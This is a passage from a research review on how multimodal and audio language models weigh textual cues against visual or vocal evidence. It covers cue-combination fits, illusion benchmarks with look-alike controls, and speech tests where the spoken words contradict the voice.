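For every model and dataset, undamaged passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as undamaged images, as expected, since the passages stated the answer and the images had to be interpreted. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave more weight to vision on every dataset, with ratios between 0.56 and 0.68. Gemma3-4B weighted the two sources almost equally on two datasets and gave more weight to text on the third. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave more weight to text, though only slightly on documents.

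These measurements are directly relevant to "blind faith in text", because Barua and colleagues took their passages about documents and photographs from Deng and colleagues' collection. A model with no special preference for text could still show much of the text-following seen on that material. Deng and colleagues themselves found that models tended to follow the image when they were more certain about it than about the text.

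This does not show that the ten models in the original study weigh text and images properly, since nobody measured how much weight they give each source. When accurate text conflicts with the answer a model gives from the image alone, that answer is usually wrong, and the visual evidence behind it is probably weak. A model that weighed the image properly should therefore follow accurate text noticeably more often than misleading text. However, LLaVA-NeXT-7B followed the text in 86% of conflicts both when the text was accurate and when it was misleading.

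A model that gives text too much weight also needs a different remedy from one that gets weak evidence from the image. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with misleading text. Its accuracy on photographs with misleading descriptions rose from 29% to 71%, whereas telling it to focus on the image had raised accuracy only to 34%. Its accuracy without any description did not improve (79% before training and 77% after), which suggests that training changed how it weighed the text rather than how well it read images.

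### The ruler experiment

In an experiment modelled on studies of human cue combination, Xie and Alanwar used positions on a line because an answer can fall between two positions, which isn't possible with "blue" and "grey". They gave six open models an image of a red marker on a ruled line numbered from 0 to 1, and a sentence giving the marker's position, either exactly or as a range such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". The experimenters made the marker blurrier and the image noisier in six steps, and widened the range in six steps.

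Xie and Alanwar first measured each model's errors with the image alone and with the sentence alone. They then combined the two sources, which disagreed by up to 0.10. To estimate the weight on the image, they fitted the model's answers to the position in the image and the midpoint of the range in the sentence. They also calculated the ideal weight for all 36 combinations from the single-source errors, using the same formula as Ernst and Banks, which is ideal when the errors are Gaussian. They then compared the actual weight with the ideal one. If the ideal weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the model's weight rises only from 0.2 to 0.5, the slope of actual weight against ideal weight is 0.5.

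All six slopes were positive, ranging from 0.23 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.99 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The last two are nearly ideal under the Gaussian formula, but that formula describes a range poorly. The range "between 0.4 and 0.6" rules out positions outside it without favouring the midpoint, so if the image clearly shows the marker at 0.57, the best answer is close to 0.57. Measured against an observer that treats the range this way, the slopes fell to between 0.11 and 0.82, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 0.69.

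The models seem to combine the two sources even when the prompt does not tell them to. When Xie and Alanwar removed that instruction for five of the models, the slopes were still between 0.21 and 0.71, and four of the five rose. Removing the ruler from the image had a larger effect. Five models then gave the image an average weight of 0.07 or less, where the ideal was between 0.02 and 0.20. However, models sometimes favour the image. With a clean image and an exact sentence, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the image a weight of 0.70, although the sentence was more precise.

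### Copying that looks like averaging

Between 39% and 78% of the answers in the ruler experiment were exactly the midpoint of the stated range. These answers apparently did not depend on the image, so the average weights are harder to interpret.

Suppose the image shows the marker at 0.60 and the midpoint of the range is 0.50. A model that gives the image a weight of 0.3 answers 0.53 every time. Another model answers 0.50 in 70 trials out of 100 and 0.60 in the other 30. Its average is also 0.53, so the fitted weight is again 0.3, although it never gave an answer between the two sources. If a model copies the text in a share c of trials and gives the image a weight r in the rest, the fitted weight is

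w = (1 − c)·r

With 60% copying and a fitted weight of 0.3, the image's weight in the remaining trials is 0.75.

Copying can also look like sensitivity to reliability. If a model copies 90% of exact statements but only 50% of wide ranges, and otherwise reads the image, its fitted weight on the image rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The model does respond to the quality of the text, but by changing how often it uses the image. An overseer who knew only the average weight might expect every answer to draw partly on the image, when at least half ignore it.

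Plotting the individual answers distinguishes a mixture, which forms two clusters, from a blend, which forms one. Discarding the copied answers and refitting is risky because a model may copy mostly when the image is hard to read, and the remaining trials would then make its visual weight look too high. Barua and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem because it gives log-odds for each question. If a model used only the text on some questions and only the image on others, two fixed weights would predict those log-odds poorly.

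The same ambiguity affects tests of larger models. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) edited the signs in street photographs to suggest a different place and asked 20 models for the coordinates of the scene. The misleading signs moved every model's guesses towards the false location on average, compared with its guesses for the same photographs with the text erased. Depending on the model, between 6.5% and 20.1% of guesses landed within 50 km of the false location. An average shift of 500 km could come from a tenth of the guesses jumping 5,000 km to the false location while the rest stay put. Li and colleagues report both the average shift and the share of guesses near the false location, which together suggest that part of the shift may come from guesses that followed the sign outright. Neither figure is a weight, because the experiment did not measure how strong each source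 was.

### The Bayesian Consistency Score

A model can adjust in the right direction without reaching the ideal weight. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) developed a score that measures only the direction of the adjustment. They asked nine models to estimate the position of a marker, the ratio of two line lengths and the straight-line distance between the ends of a path. Each prompt included earlier trials, from which a model could learn what values to expect.

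For each model and task, the researchers estimated how far the answers moved from the true value towards a fixed expectation. This gives the prior weight, which is one minus the weight on the measurement. They then made five changes that should raise a Bayesian observer's prior weight by making the prior more precise or the measurement noisier. Two changes blurred the image, one by a constant amount and the other by increasing amounts. A third supplied a longer history of trials. The last two changed the instructions to tell the model that the data were noisy. One of these also asked it to act as a Bayesian observer, and the other gave it the range of recent values.

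A change scores +1 if the prior weight rises or stays the same and −1 if it falls. It scores 0 if the new weight exceeds 0.9, because the model is then almost ignoring the stimulus. With five changes in each of three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15. The published task scores add up to 11.9 for GPT-5 Mini, 10.9 for Llama 4 Maverick, 6.8 for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has the lowest total, 0.7.

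If each change independently had an equal chance of scoring +1 or −1, the total would average zero with a standard deviation of 3.9. By that rough standard, only the top two totals are clearly better than chance. The scoring of ties is another weakness, because a model that read every stimulus perfectly and never used a prior would have a weight of zero throughout and score 15 without adjusting to anything.

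GPT-5 Mini's results show why it is not enough to check the direction in which a model's weighting changes. In the path task, its error relative to that of always guessing the middle of the range was about 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone. If those errors were unbiased and independent, the ideal weight on the image would be about 0.0025. Yet the image still affected its answers when it had both sources. Ma and colleagues conclude that high accuracy can hide poor handling of uncertainty. Llama 4 Maverick had lower errors than Ma and colleagues' reliability-weighted average of its text-only and image-only answers. It may combine the sources in a way that no fixed pair of weights can describe.

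### Limits of the fitted weights

Answer likelihoods only approximate a model's beliefs. To check them, Barua and colleagues let the models reason and then choose between the two answers as lettered options. They asked each question twice with the letters swapped and kept the 75 to 80% of cases in which the model chose the same answer both times. The choices agreed with the sign of the log-odds in 75 to 82% of those cases. Agreement was 82 to 94% in the third of cases with the strongest log-odds and 63 to 69% in the weakest third. The weights therefore predict answers least reliably when the two answers have similar likelihoods.

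Noise in the measured evidence can also distort the weights. A noisy measurement predicts the outcome less well, so fitting underestimates its weight. On real-world scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio of text weight to vision weight was 1.44 when the experimenters fitted individual questions but 1.09 when they fitted averages over many questions. Noise may therefore explain part of the model's apparent preference for text.

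The method also measures the strength of the evidence through the model's own answers. If a model extracts almost nothing from an image even when the image is its only source, e_V is close to zero, and the experimenter records weak evidence even if a person would find the picture clear. The vision weight could still be 1, because it measures how much influence the image keeps when text is present, not how well the model uses images in general.

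Barua and colleagues always put the image before the passage, and order may matter a great deal. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting passages, one as ordinary text and one as an image of text. On one of their two datasets, reversing the order changed which format eight of the models favoured. Most of these eight favoured whichever came last, but Deng and colleagues had found the opposite in Phi3.5, which followed the text more when it came first. Not every model prefers text, either. In Lee, Yoon and Kim's tests on the same dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the image about nine to twelve times as often as the text, depending on the order.

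Researchers have fitted the two-weight model only to small open models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, and the largest model in the ruler experiment had 32 billion. Lee, Li and Ma and their colleagues included larger commercial models in their studies but didn't estimate β_T and β_V.

The prior is the least tested part of the equation. Barua and colleagues varied the passages and images but did not vary the priors independently. When they fitted a weight for the prior, it was close to 1 in three models, as Bayes' rule requires, but between 0.53 and 0.66 in Qwen3.5-4B. The models also had little overall prior preference for either answer to the questions in the study, unlike for a question about the number of legs on a dog.

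The equation is also harder to apply to the five-legged dog. "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't mention a dog, so asking the question without the picture doesn't measure the model's prior about dogs. That prior affects the answer only when the model recognises the animal in the picture, and the subtraction then counts it as visual evidence for "four". A picture of the same dog with four legs helps as a matched control. The log-odds for both pictures include the prior, so subtracting one from the other largely removes it and leaves the effect of the extra leg.

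## Illusions, reversed illusions and look-alikes

In a counterfactual image, what the picture shows conflicts with what is usually true. An optical illusion adds a third element, what the picture seems to show. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in short fins. The fins spread outwards on one line and fold back along the other like arrowheads, and people see the first line as longer. Psychologists use the term "inducers" for the parts of a picture that cause such an effect, in this case the fins.

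If two lines are plainly unequal, an observer that compares them accurately gives the same answer as one that judges them the way people do. In a Müller-Lyer figure, the lines are equal but the one with spreading fins looks longer to people, so the first observer answers "same" and the second picks the line with spreading fins.

A drawback of famous line-length illusions is that their published explanations usually mention both that the lines are equal and that one looks longer, so a model can give either answer from memory.

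Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, asked both what was physically true of a figure and how it appeared. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of 28 genuine illusions, while the majority answers of 52 people were right on both for only 62.5% of the figures they saw. The researchers then made the apparent differences real, for example by enlarging the circle that already looked larger. On the altered versions of the figures it had got entirely right, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly only 14% of the time. In 81% of cases it was right about how the figure looked but wrong about what was physically true. It might, for example, correctly name the circle that looked larger but say that the two were the same size. Its earlier success therefore doesn't show that it had compared the shapes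 in the pictures.

### Pictures that only look like illusions

This kind of control comes from *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024). For each of ten well-known illusions, Ullman made a look-alike that contains no illusion. The Müller-Lyer look-alike has fins on lines of very different lengths. The look-alike for the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, is an ordinary duck. An earlier benchmark, HallusionBench, included similar pictures as controls for genuine illusions, but Ullman made them the main test.

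Ullman showed eight models the illusions, the look-alikes and some simplified controls, and scored each answer by whether it matched what a person would say. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised the genuine illusions but also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the look-alikes as illusions. The other five models did poorly on every kind of picture, so little can be inferred from their errors on the look-alikes.

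The three leading models also described some of the simplified controls as illusions. The wording of the questions may have contributed, since "Are the horizontal lines crooked or straight?" is a typical question about an illusion. The study used one look-alike per illusion and had one person score the answers, so it shows that the error occurs but not how common it is.

The table shows how three observers would answer "Which line is longer?" for different versions of the Müller-Lyer figure. The reversed version swaps the fins between the lines.

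| Picture | Compares the lines accurately | Judges as people do | Recalls that the lines are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: equal lines, fins favour the top one | same | top | same |
| Reversed: equal lines, fins favour the bottom one | same | bottom | same |
| Look-alike: top line much longer, fins favour it | top | top | same |
| Control: equal lines, no fins | same | same | same |

Only the look-alike shows whether an observer is comparing the lines accurately or recalling an answer. The reversed figure shows whether an observer that names a line is following the fins or just tends to say "top".

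### VI-Probe

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced VI-Probe, a large benchmark that uses look-alikes. This is a different group from Sun, Tu and colleagues, who built PriVE-Bench. VI-Probe covers 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, each in four versions. The original has equal targets, such as two lines of the same length. The inverted version is a look-alike in which the targets really differ, at ten graded strengths. Two controls, one with equal targets and one with unequal targets, leave out the inducers, which are the parts of the image that cause the illusion.

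The researchers asked two opposite questions about each picture, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether they were different lengths. They gave a model credit for a picture only if it answered both correctly, so a model that always says "yes" scores zero. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same reply to both questions 47% of the time, so many of its errors reflect trouble with the questions and not only with the pictures.

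GPT-5 was right on 91.72% of the originals and 4.45% of the look-alikes. Without inducers, it was right on 96.55% of the equal pairs and 52.24% of the unequal ones. Sun and colleagues compare the two drops in a ratio that they call the illusion multiplier:

R = |A_original − A_look-alike| / |A_equal control − A_unequal control|

where A is accuracy. (They also add 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For GPT-5, this gives

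R = (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 ≈ 1.97

Making the targets unequal therefore lowered GPT-5's accuracy about twice as much when the inducers were present as when they were absent. Sun and colleagues interpret an R well above 1 as "memory override", meaning that the model's memory of the illusion overrides the visual input. They take a value near 1 to mean that perception and memory compete, and a value below 1 to mean that vision is the bottleneck.

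Average accuracy would have hidden GPT-5's problem. A model that always answers "same" gets every original right and every look-alike wrong, so it averages 50%. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both averaged 48%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on about half of the originals and about half of the look-alikes.

The best evidence that GPT-5 relied on recall comes from the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Sun and colleagues report in their supplement that when they deleted the two central circles and still asked whether they were the same size, GPT-5 said yes every time. It also recognised 83% of unequal pairs when they had no surrounding circles, but none when they did. Weak vision alone cannot easily explain these results together.

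Claude Opus 4.1 had nearly the same scores on the unequal pairs, 80% and 0%, but never consistently called the missing circles equal. A model can therefore fail on look-alikes without defaulting to the textbook answer as strongly as GPT-5 does. The deletion test is less informative for the Müller-Lyer figure, because the fins still mark where the lines would end and the gaps between them are equal.

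### What R leaves out

The table shows accuracy in per cent for five models. The GPT-4o-mini figures cover only size illusions. The last column is the drop in accuracy from originals to look-alikes minus the drop from equal to unequal controls. Unlike R, this difference is signed, so it can be negative.

| Model | Original | Look-alike | Equal control | Unequal control | R | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
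| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 | +43.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 | +0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 | −27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 | −55.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 66.9 | 94.2 | 53.3 | 1.15 | −88.0 |

GPT-4o-mini did far better on look-alikes than on originals, the opposite of what recalling the textbook answer would produce. Its R is still above 1, and higher than the 1.04 of GPT-4o, which did much worse on look-alikes. Sun and colleagues call GPT-4o-mini's pattern inverted, but R alone would place it among the models with memory override.

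R can also be low because a model's vision is weak. Qwen2.5-VL-3B missed 89% of the real differences even without inducers, which made the denominator very large. A model that cannot detect the difference in the controls might still recall the textbook answer whenever it recognises a figure, and this would not show up in R. The signed difference has the same problem, so readers need to see the four accuracies alongside either number.

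GPT-5 missed 48% of the unequal controls and 96% of the look-alikes. About half of its failures on look-alikes might therefore have occurred without the inducers. The rest may not all come from memory, since fins and circles also clutter the picture. Adding unfamiliar shapes that cover the same area would show how much clutter matters.

The graded strengths should help, because a model that uses the evidence ought to improve as the real difference grows. GPT-5 stayed at 0 to 5% on look-alikes at every strength, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of complete override. But its accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the strength rose, although larger differences should be easier to see. Unless that fall can be explained, it is hard to treat strength as a measure of how much evidence the model received. The human data are easier to interpret. Sun and colleagues found the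 strength at which people notice the change about 95% of the time, and many models still failed at higher strengths.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Sun and colleagues also told the models to rely only on direct visual perception and to disregard world knowledge and typical patterns. With this instruction, GPT-5's accuracy on size illusions rose from 1.98% to 65.95% for look-alikes but fell from 98.35% to 14.05% for originals. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 can detect the differences once it stops recalling the textbook answer, but cannot balance memory and perception.

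The scores also fit a change in GPT-5's criterion, meaning how readily it answers "different". A model that began answering "different" more readily for every figure would gain on look-alikes and lose on originals without any improvement in perception. GPT-5's average over the two kinds of figure fell from 50% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 23 points on look-alikes and lost 21 on originals, so its average barely changed. *Represented but misread*, a 2026 paper on judgements by language models, found that manipulating response bias mainly changed the criterion, so a prompt could plausibly do the same.

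The controls rule out the simplest version of that explanation. With the same prompt, GPT-5 still got 100% of the equal controls right, and its accuracy on unequal controls rose only from 60% to 65%. If its criterion changed, it did so only for figures that look like illusions. For example, GPT-5 might have taken "direct visual perception" to mean how the figure looks to people.

If GPT-5 did start comparing the lines, the fins might have distorted the comparison, as they do for people, and led it to call equal lines different. Asking which line is longer would help to separate this explanation from a mere readiness to say "different", because only a distorted comparison should consistently favour the line with spreading fins. VI-Probe's yes/no questions cannot show whether the model favours one line.

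Drawing alignment marks and grids on the picture produced a smaller trade-off in the other direction, raising accuracy on original size illusions by about 6 points on average and lowering it on look-alikes by about 5.

In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) later tested Gemini Flash models on VI-Probe images used in a 2026 competition, giving them tools for drawing lines and cropping. To check whether a line was straight, the models usually drew a correct straight reference line next to it. They then often reported that the original line was straight, even when the two visibly diverged.

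Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, removed or weakened the elements that induce the illusion before showing the images to Claude Opus 4.6. For example, they isolated the target circles and laid a mirrored copy of one over the other. With tailored prompts and a majority vote over five answers, the model scored 98.6% on originals and 82.4% on look-alikes. Without these measures, it had scored only 63% on a small labelled sample. The gain doesn't measure better perception alone, because some prompts also changed how large a difference the model should report. The prompt for Müller-Lyer figures told it to answer "not equal" only if the difference was dramatic.

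### Eight levels of instruction

*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested newer models and asked them about appearance as well as physical fact. It used 25 illusions, each drawn as an original, a reversed figure and a control without the inducers. Each version had four drawings with different colours, sizes and layouts, making 300 images in total.

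For each image, Watanabe used eight levels of instruction:

1. a false statement that the side opposite the illusion is larger, followed by a question about appearance;
2. a neutral question about appearance;
3. the same question with a warning not to be fooled;
4. a question about the physical fact;
5. a question about appearance, with the information that the figure is an illusion;
6. the same, with the kind of illusion;
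7. the same, with the illusion's name;
8. the same, with the true answer.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each answered with thinking mode off and on. Three wordings of each question, with 16 repetitions per wording, gave 115,200 answers for each of the four combinations of model and thinking mode, or 460,800 in total.

The wording of the question mattered most. When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, or the equivalent for other figures, illusion answers made up 13% of answers for Haiku without thinking, 3% for Haiku with thinking and less than 1% for Sonnet. When the question was about appearance, illusion answers returned, making up 71 to 89% of answers even after Watanabe had stated the true answer. Of the additions to the appearance question, only the warning reduced illusion answers.

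### Measuring whether answers follow the inducers

Those high percentages are hard to interpret, because "Even so, which line looks longer?" invites the model to name a line. For the 13 illusions with two possible sides, Watanabe therefore computed

D = illusion-side answers / (illusion-side answers + other-side answers)

using the originals and reversed figures together. Suppose a model answers "top" for 80 of 100 originals in which the fins favour the top line. If it does the same for 100 reversed figures, in which they favour the bottom line, only 80 of its 160 side answers match the illusion and D is 0.5. A model that switches to "bottom" for 80 of the reversed figures has a D of 1. On the originals alone, the two models look the same.

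At the neutral level, D was 0.81 for Sonnet with thinking and 0.79 for Haiku with thinking. After Watanabe stated the true answer, D was 0.85 and 0.77. Haiku without thinking stayed near chance in both cases, at 0.54 and 0.55, although it often named a side. Its illusion answers would have looked persuasive without the reversed figures for comparison.

D ignores "same" answers, so a model that names a side on only a few trials can still have a high score. D also doesn't show why an answer followed the inducers.

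The remaining 12 illusions have yes/no questions, such as whether some lines look parallel, and reversing the inducers does not change the expected answer. For these, Watanabe subtracted the share of illusion answers on the controls:

Δ = p(illusion answer | original or reversed) − p(illusion answer | control)

If a model reports tilted lines in 90% of the illusion figures and 10% of the controls, Δ is 0.8. Sonnet with thinking had an average Δ of 0.33 after it was given the true answer. In that setting, the inducers had an effect in 16 of the 25 illusions by at least one of the two measures, compared with 6 for Haiku without thinking.

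Watanabe also used the false statements to set text against the picture. On the illusion figures, 81 to 87% of the answers that named a side chose the illusion side, against the statement. On controls, Sonnet chose the stated side in 84% of such answers, so the picture seems to have outweighed text that Sonnet otherwise tended to follow. With thinking off, however, Haiku chose the side opposite the statement in 69% of such answers on controls, apparently because it took "even so" as a contrast. Its answers on the illusion figures may therefore reflect the wording more than the inducers.

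### Answers prompted by recognising the figure

For five figures, models gave the illusion answer to the controls almost as often as to the illusions, or more often. They reported a spiral in the Fraser figure after Watanabe had removed the twist that makes its circles look like one. They reported that the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern moved or shimmered even when the features that cause the effect were missing. They also reported a triangle in the Kanizsa figure after Watanabe had turned the notches in its three discs outwards. These answers made up at least 90% of the total in every setting. In a check before the main experiment, the models' thinking summaries contained the illusion's name and typical answer before the models replied.

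The fifth figure, the rotating snakes, shows that one answer can be partly prior-driven and partly evidence-driven. People see its coloured rings rotate, but not when the order of light and dark patches alternates. Models reported rotation in 92 to 100% of answers to the alternating version, which suggests that they had recognised the figure. On the versions that do produce the illusion, Sonnet with thinking almost always named the direction that the patches predicted (D = 0.99), while Haiku gave the same direction whatever the patches predicted. Sonnet's report of rotation was therefore largely prior-driven, but the direction it gave was evidence-driven.

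A Δ of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gives the illusion answer to every control, Δ cannot be positive, even if the inducers would have produced that answer on their own. The same problem arises with an ordinary four-legged dog, where the prior and the evidence support the same answer.

### Two studies that are compatible

Sun and colleagues found models that recalled textbook answers and missed real differences, while Watanabe found models whose answers often followed the inducers. These results don't contradict each other. Sun and colleagues tested 15 models from 2025, of which GPT-5 relied most clearly on recall. In October 2026, Watanabe tested two models from a single developer. Newer models may be better at using the picture, but these studies can't measure the change because they have no models in common.

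Their questions and pictures also differ. VI-Probe asks whether the targets are the same, while most of Watanabe's questions ask how the picture looks. A model could recall that two lines are equal when asked whether they are, but base its answer on the fins when asked how the lines look.

Watanabe's reversed figures swap the inducers but keep the targets equal, so "same" is still the right answer to the physical question. A model can do very well on that question by recalling that famous illusions contain no real difference. Watanabe tested real differences of 10% only in controls without inducers, where Sonnet named the larger side at least 99% of the time. GPT-5's main failure was on real differences with inducers present, which Watanabe did not test.

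A combined test would vary the fins and the line lengths independently. The fins could make either line look longer, and the lines could be equal or differ in either direction. Answers about physical length should then depend only on the actual lengths, while answers about appearance could depend on both the lengths and the fins.

### When an illusion answer is evidence-driven

Testing an obscure illusion makes recall less likely but does not remove the need for a reversed figure. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) showed people and models a slanted line segment inside a circle and a column of 11 dots at the right edge, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot, but the average answer from 131 people fell between the fourth and fifth dots. Five models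 also answered too low, with averages from 4.3 to 8.0. None of the four models asked to name the figure could do so in 80 attempts.

Because the correct dot is at the top, every error is downwards, so a model that guessed numbers would appear to share the human bias. The researchers also asked for the dot's position counted from the bottom. The two numbers should add up to 12 if an observer has one dot in mind. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 4.3 from the top and 4.0 from the bottom, which looks more like a preference for certain numbers than a judgement about the line. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 7.1 and 5.0, which is consistent with a single dot. If the researchers flipped the picture so that the line pointed at the bottom dot, answers based on the line would move with it, but answers based on a number preference would not.

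An answer that changes with the inducers is evidence-driven even if it is physically wrong. The fins are relevant evidence if the question is how the picture looks, but not if the question is which line is longer. Even then, naming the line with spreading fins reflects something in the picture. If the illusion is famous, the correct answer "same" can come entirely from memory, so a wrong answer can be stronger evidence that the model used the image.

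In VI-Probe, GPT-4o-mini was right on 94% of the controls, which showed equal targets without the inducers, but on only 20% of the original illusions. Adding the inducers apparently led it to call equal targets different. Because the questions were yes/no, the results do not show whether it would have chosen the same side as people.

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a few trials in which Kimi-k2.5 said that the Ebbinghaus circle with larger neighbours looked bigger, whereas people usually see it as smaller. Since this is not the textbook answer, it may be a response to the surrounding circles, but the model could also have remembered the textbook explanation the wrong way round.

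A model whose answers follow the inducers perfectly may still not see the illusion as people do. It may have learned that the line with spreading fins looks longer, found those fins in the picture and named that line. Watanabe notes that the data cannot separate human-like bias from learned descriptions of how such figures look. Human descriptions may not be necessary for illusion-like effects, since *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports graded responses to brightness illusions in networks trained to remove noise from images.

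Measuring the size of the effect would help distinguish a distorted comparison from a learned rule. An experimenter could lengthen the line that looks shorter until the model chose each line equally often, then repeat the procedure with longer fins or a different angle. If the fins distort the comparison, the length at which the choices balance should change smoothly with the fins. A model that only applies the rule should keep choosing the same line however long the other becomes, or switch at a point that does not depend on the size of the fins. Watanabe's published drawing code has settings for fin length and angle, so it could produce the figures for this test.

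## Speech models and robots

The same tests also work with evidence other than still pictures. Audio language models take sound as input and answer in text or speech. A speech recording contains both words and a voice, and the two can support different answers, as when a frightened caller insists that everything is fine. To find out whether a model uses the voice, researchers test it on recordings in which the voice conflicts with the words, much as they use altered pictures that conflict with general knowledge.

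### When the words contradict the voice

*Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) introduces VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 synthetic clips whose words make a false claim about the voice. In one, an elderly-sounding speaker claims to be a child. The ten tasks include judging age, emotion, pitch and the number of speakers. Each multiple-choice question asks about the sound, and its options include the true answer and the one the words imply.

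Twelve models from 2025 or earlier chose the true answer 15% of the time and the answer implied by the words 64% of the time. Answers implied by the words made up about 76% of the models' errors, compared with roughly 40% if they had picked wrong options at random, so poor audio perception alone cannot explain the result. These answers fit the definition of prior-driven even though the words are part of the recording, because they would stay the same if the voice changed.

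Pang and colleagues also played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but preserves pitch, loudness and tone. Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose from 17% to 39%, and the rate at which it chose the answer implied by the words fell from 69% to 29%, about what guessing would give. The model could use some of the acoustic evidence once the words no longer suggested a different answer.

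Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, avoided the conflict by using neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. They compared each model's accuracy with

expected accuracy = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that name emotion i and qᵢ is the share of clips with that emotion. This is the score the model would get if its answers had no connection to the clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the five models tested with audio, scored 34.9% against an expected 12.8%. With only the transcripts, for which "neutral" was always correct, it scored 96.6%, but the expected score was also 96.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models largely transcribe instead of listening. The 22-point margin on the audio shows that the voice still had some influence.

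Sound can also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), models rarely reported pain when they read neutral sentences. When gpt-realtime heard the same sentences, it reported pain in 85% of the clips that contained none. Like the other models, it could not distinguish clips with pain from clips without it. In signal-detection terms, the sound shifted the model's criterion but gave it no sensitivity.

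VoxParadox is a stress test, because people seldom make false claims about their own voices. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) used mismatches found in existing recordings. Adding the audio corrected for a misleading transcript in almost a quarter of the mismatched clips from one collection but only about 3% of those from another.

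### What a recording adds to its transcript

Silence is a poor blind test for the voice because it removes the words too. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, therefore replaced each recording with a synthetic reading of its transcript, once in a female voice and once in a male one. They also tested models with the transcript alone and with the transcript and recording together. This gives two measures of what the original recording adds:

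S = accuracy with the recording − accuracy with the synthetic reading
H = accuracy with transcript and recording − accuracy with the transcript

S may partly reflect differences between natural and synthetic speech, and H may partly reflect how a model combines text with sound. A gain in both measures is therefore more convincing than a gain in only one. The table shows accuracy with the original recording in per cent, and S and H in percentage points.

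| Questions about | Models | Accuracy | S | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole recording, such as speaker or emotion | 19 open models (mean) | 46.7 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| The whole recording, such as speaker or emotion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3 | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Patterns within it, such as which word is stressed | 19 open models (mean) | 33.5 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Patterns within it, such as which word is stressed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

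On questions about stress and intonation, the open models gained almost nothing from the recording, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained a great deal. Neglecting the voice is therefore common, but not all models do it. On questions that the words can answer, both measures were close to zero, as they should be.

### Recognising a cue and acting on it

In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems, including GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on simulated phone calls. One caller cried while insisting that nothing was wrong, another sounded frightened while approving a transfer of $8,400, and a third agreed sarcastically to volunteer. In matching calls, the callers opened with the same words in a calm or sincere voice. The systems took the action that the words supported in 119 of 120 calls.

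When Bartelds and colleagues asked directly how the caller sounded, three of the four systems reliably detected the distress, fear or sarcasm. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus identified it in all 20 runs of each emotional clip and in none of the runs of the matched clips. A system can therefore give an evidence-driven answer to "Does the caller sound distressed?" and still make a prior-driven decision to end the call, based on the same recording. An overseer who tests only the question about the voice will miss the prior-driven decision.

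Instructions helped in one scenario. When the experimenters told the systems not to act on the words alone if the caller sounded distressed, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 transfers in which the caller sounded frightened, but they still ended 19 of the 20 calls in which the caller was crying.

A system might also ignore a caller's tone because nobody has told it that tone should affect the decision. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, examined this with 183 scenarios in which the sound changes the correct action but the words stay the same. For each system that could also work from text, the measure was

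gain = (score with audio − score with transcript) for the system − the same difference for a words-only pipeline

The words-only pipeline transcribes the call and gives a language model only the text. Subtracting its difference removes changes that come from transcription errors.

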